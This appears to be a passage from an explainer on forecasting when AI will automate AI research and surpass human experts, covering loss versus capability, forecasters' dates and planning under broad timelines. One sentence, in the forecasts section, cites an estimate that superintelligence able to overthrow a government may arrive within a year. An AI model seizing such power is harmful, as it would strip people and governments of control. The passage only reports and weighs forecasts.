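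Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later trial-and-error stage of training that loss does not measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

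The data have other gaps. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or just trained larger models. Mowshowitz mentions that after GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

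### Who expects what

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include METR's findings and AI's rapid progress in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

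Others expect a longer wait but now allow for a short one. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His two forecasts concern different events, but together they suggest the same early risk and long tail as the simple model. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano falls between Erdil and Kokotajlo. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

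One reason to expect later dates is that success on tests may not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from test scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or a little over five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would be about a year and a half behind the tests at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, in which case it doesn't correspond to a fixed delay.

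Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who also wrote in November 2026, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects, since a hospital or a court cannot rearrange its work every few months. If they are right, a forecaster could correctly date the arrival of the superhuman researcher and still predict its effects on most jobs decades too early. Their argument is less helpful for dating the researcher itself, because an AI company can change its methods much faster than a hospital can.

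### Planning with a wide range

When informed people disagree this much, supporters of "broad timelines" recommend that planners take all the forecasters seriously instead of picking the most convincing one. They argue that the evidence is too thin to rule out either early or late dates, and that adopting a narrow range means assuming that equally competent people are almost certainly wrong. They also point out that individual experts' own ranges often span decades, even when the public hears only one year.

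The width of a forecast's distribution affects which projects are worth starting. Suppose a five-year project begins in August 2026 and is useful only if it finishes before the Automated Coder arrives. Under Lifland's full distribution, it has perhaps a 40 percent chance of finishing in time, so it might still be worth starting if it is valuable, even though it would seem pointless judged by his median of January 2030 alone. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance is less than 10 percent. Supporters of broad timelines therefore want some people to prepare for AI that comes very soon, when society is least ready, while others train students or build new fields of research.

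One reply is that early dates deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify. People planning for 2028 know roughly which companies and governments they will be dealing with, while plans for 2040 may not suit the world of that time. Much of the work for an early date would also be useful if AI came later. This is a good argument for giving early dates extra weight, but not for dropping projects that need ten years, because a project like that started in 2036 would not be finished by 2040.

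An official who hears a wide range, such as "between 2027 and 2070", may also use it as an excuse to choose the most convenient year or to wait until the experts agree. Such a range is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any outcome fits inside it. Forecasters can partly avoid these problems by giving a probability for each period, such as the next two years and the five after that, so that others can compare their records.

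Waiting for agreement is riskiest if AI progress does keep accelerating itself. The acceleration would be hard to recognize at first, while AI's contribution to research was still small, and by the time it was obvious, the remaining milestones might be only months apart.
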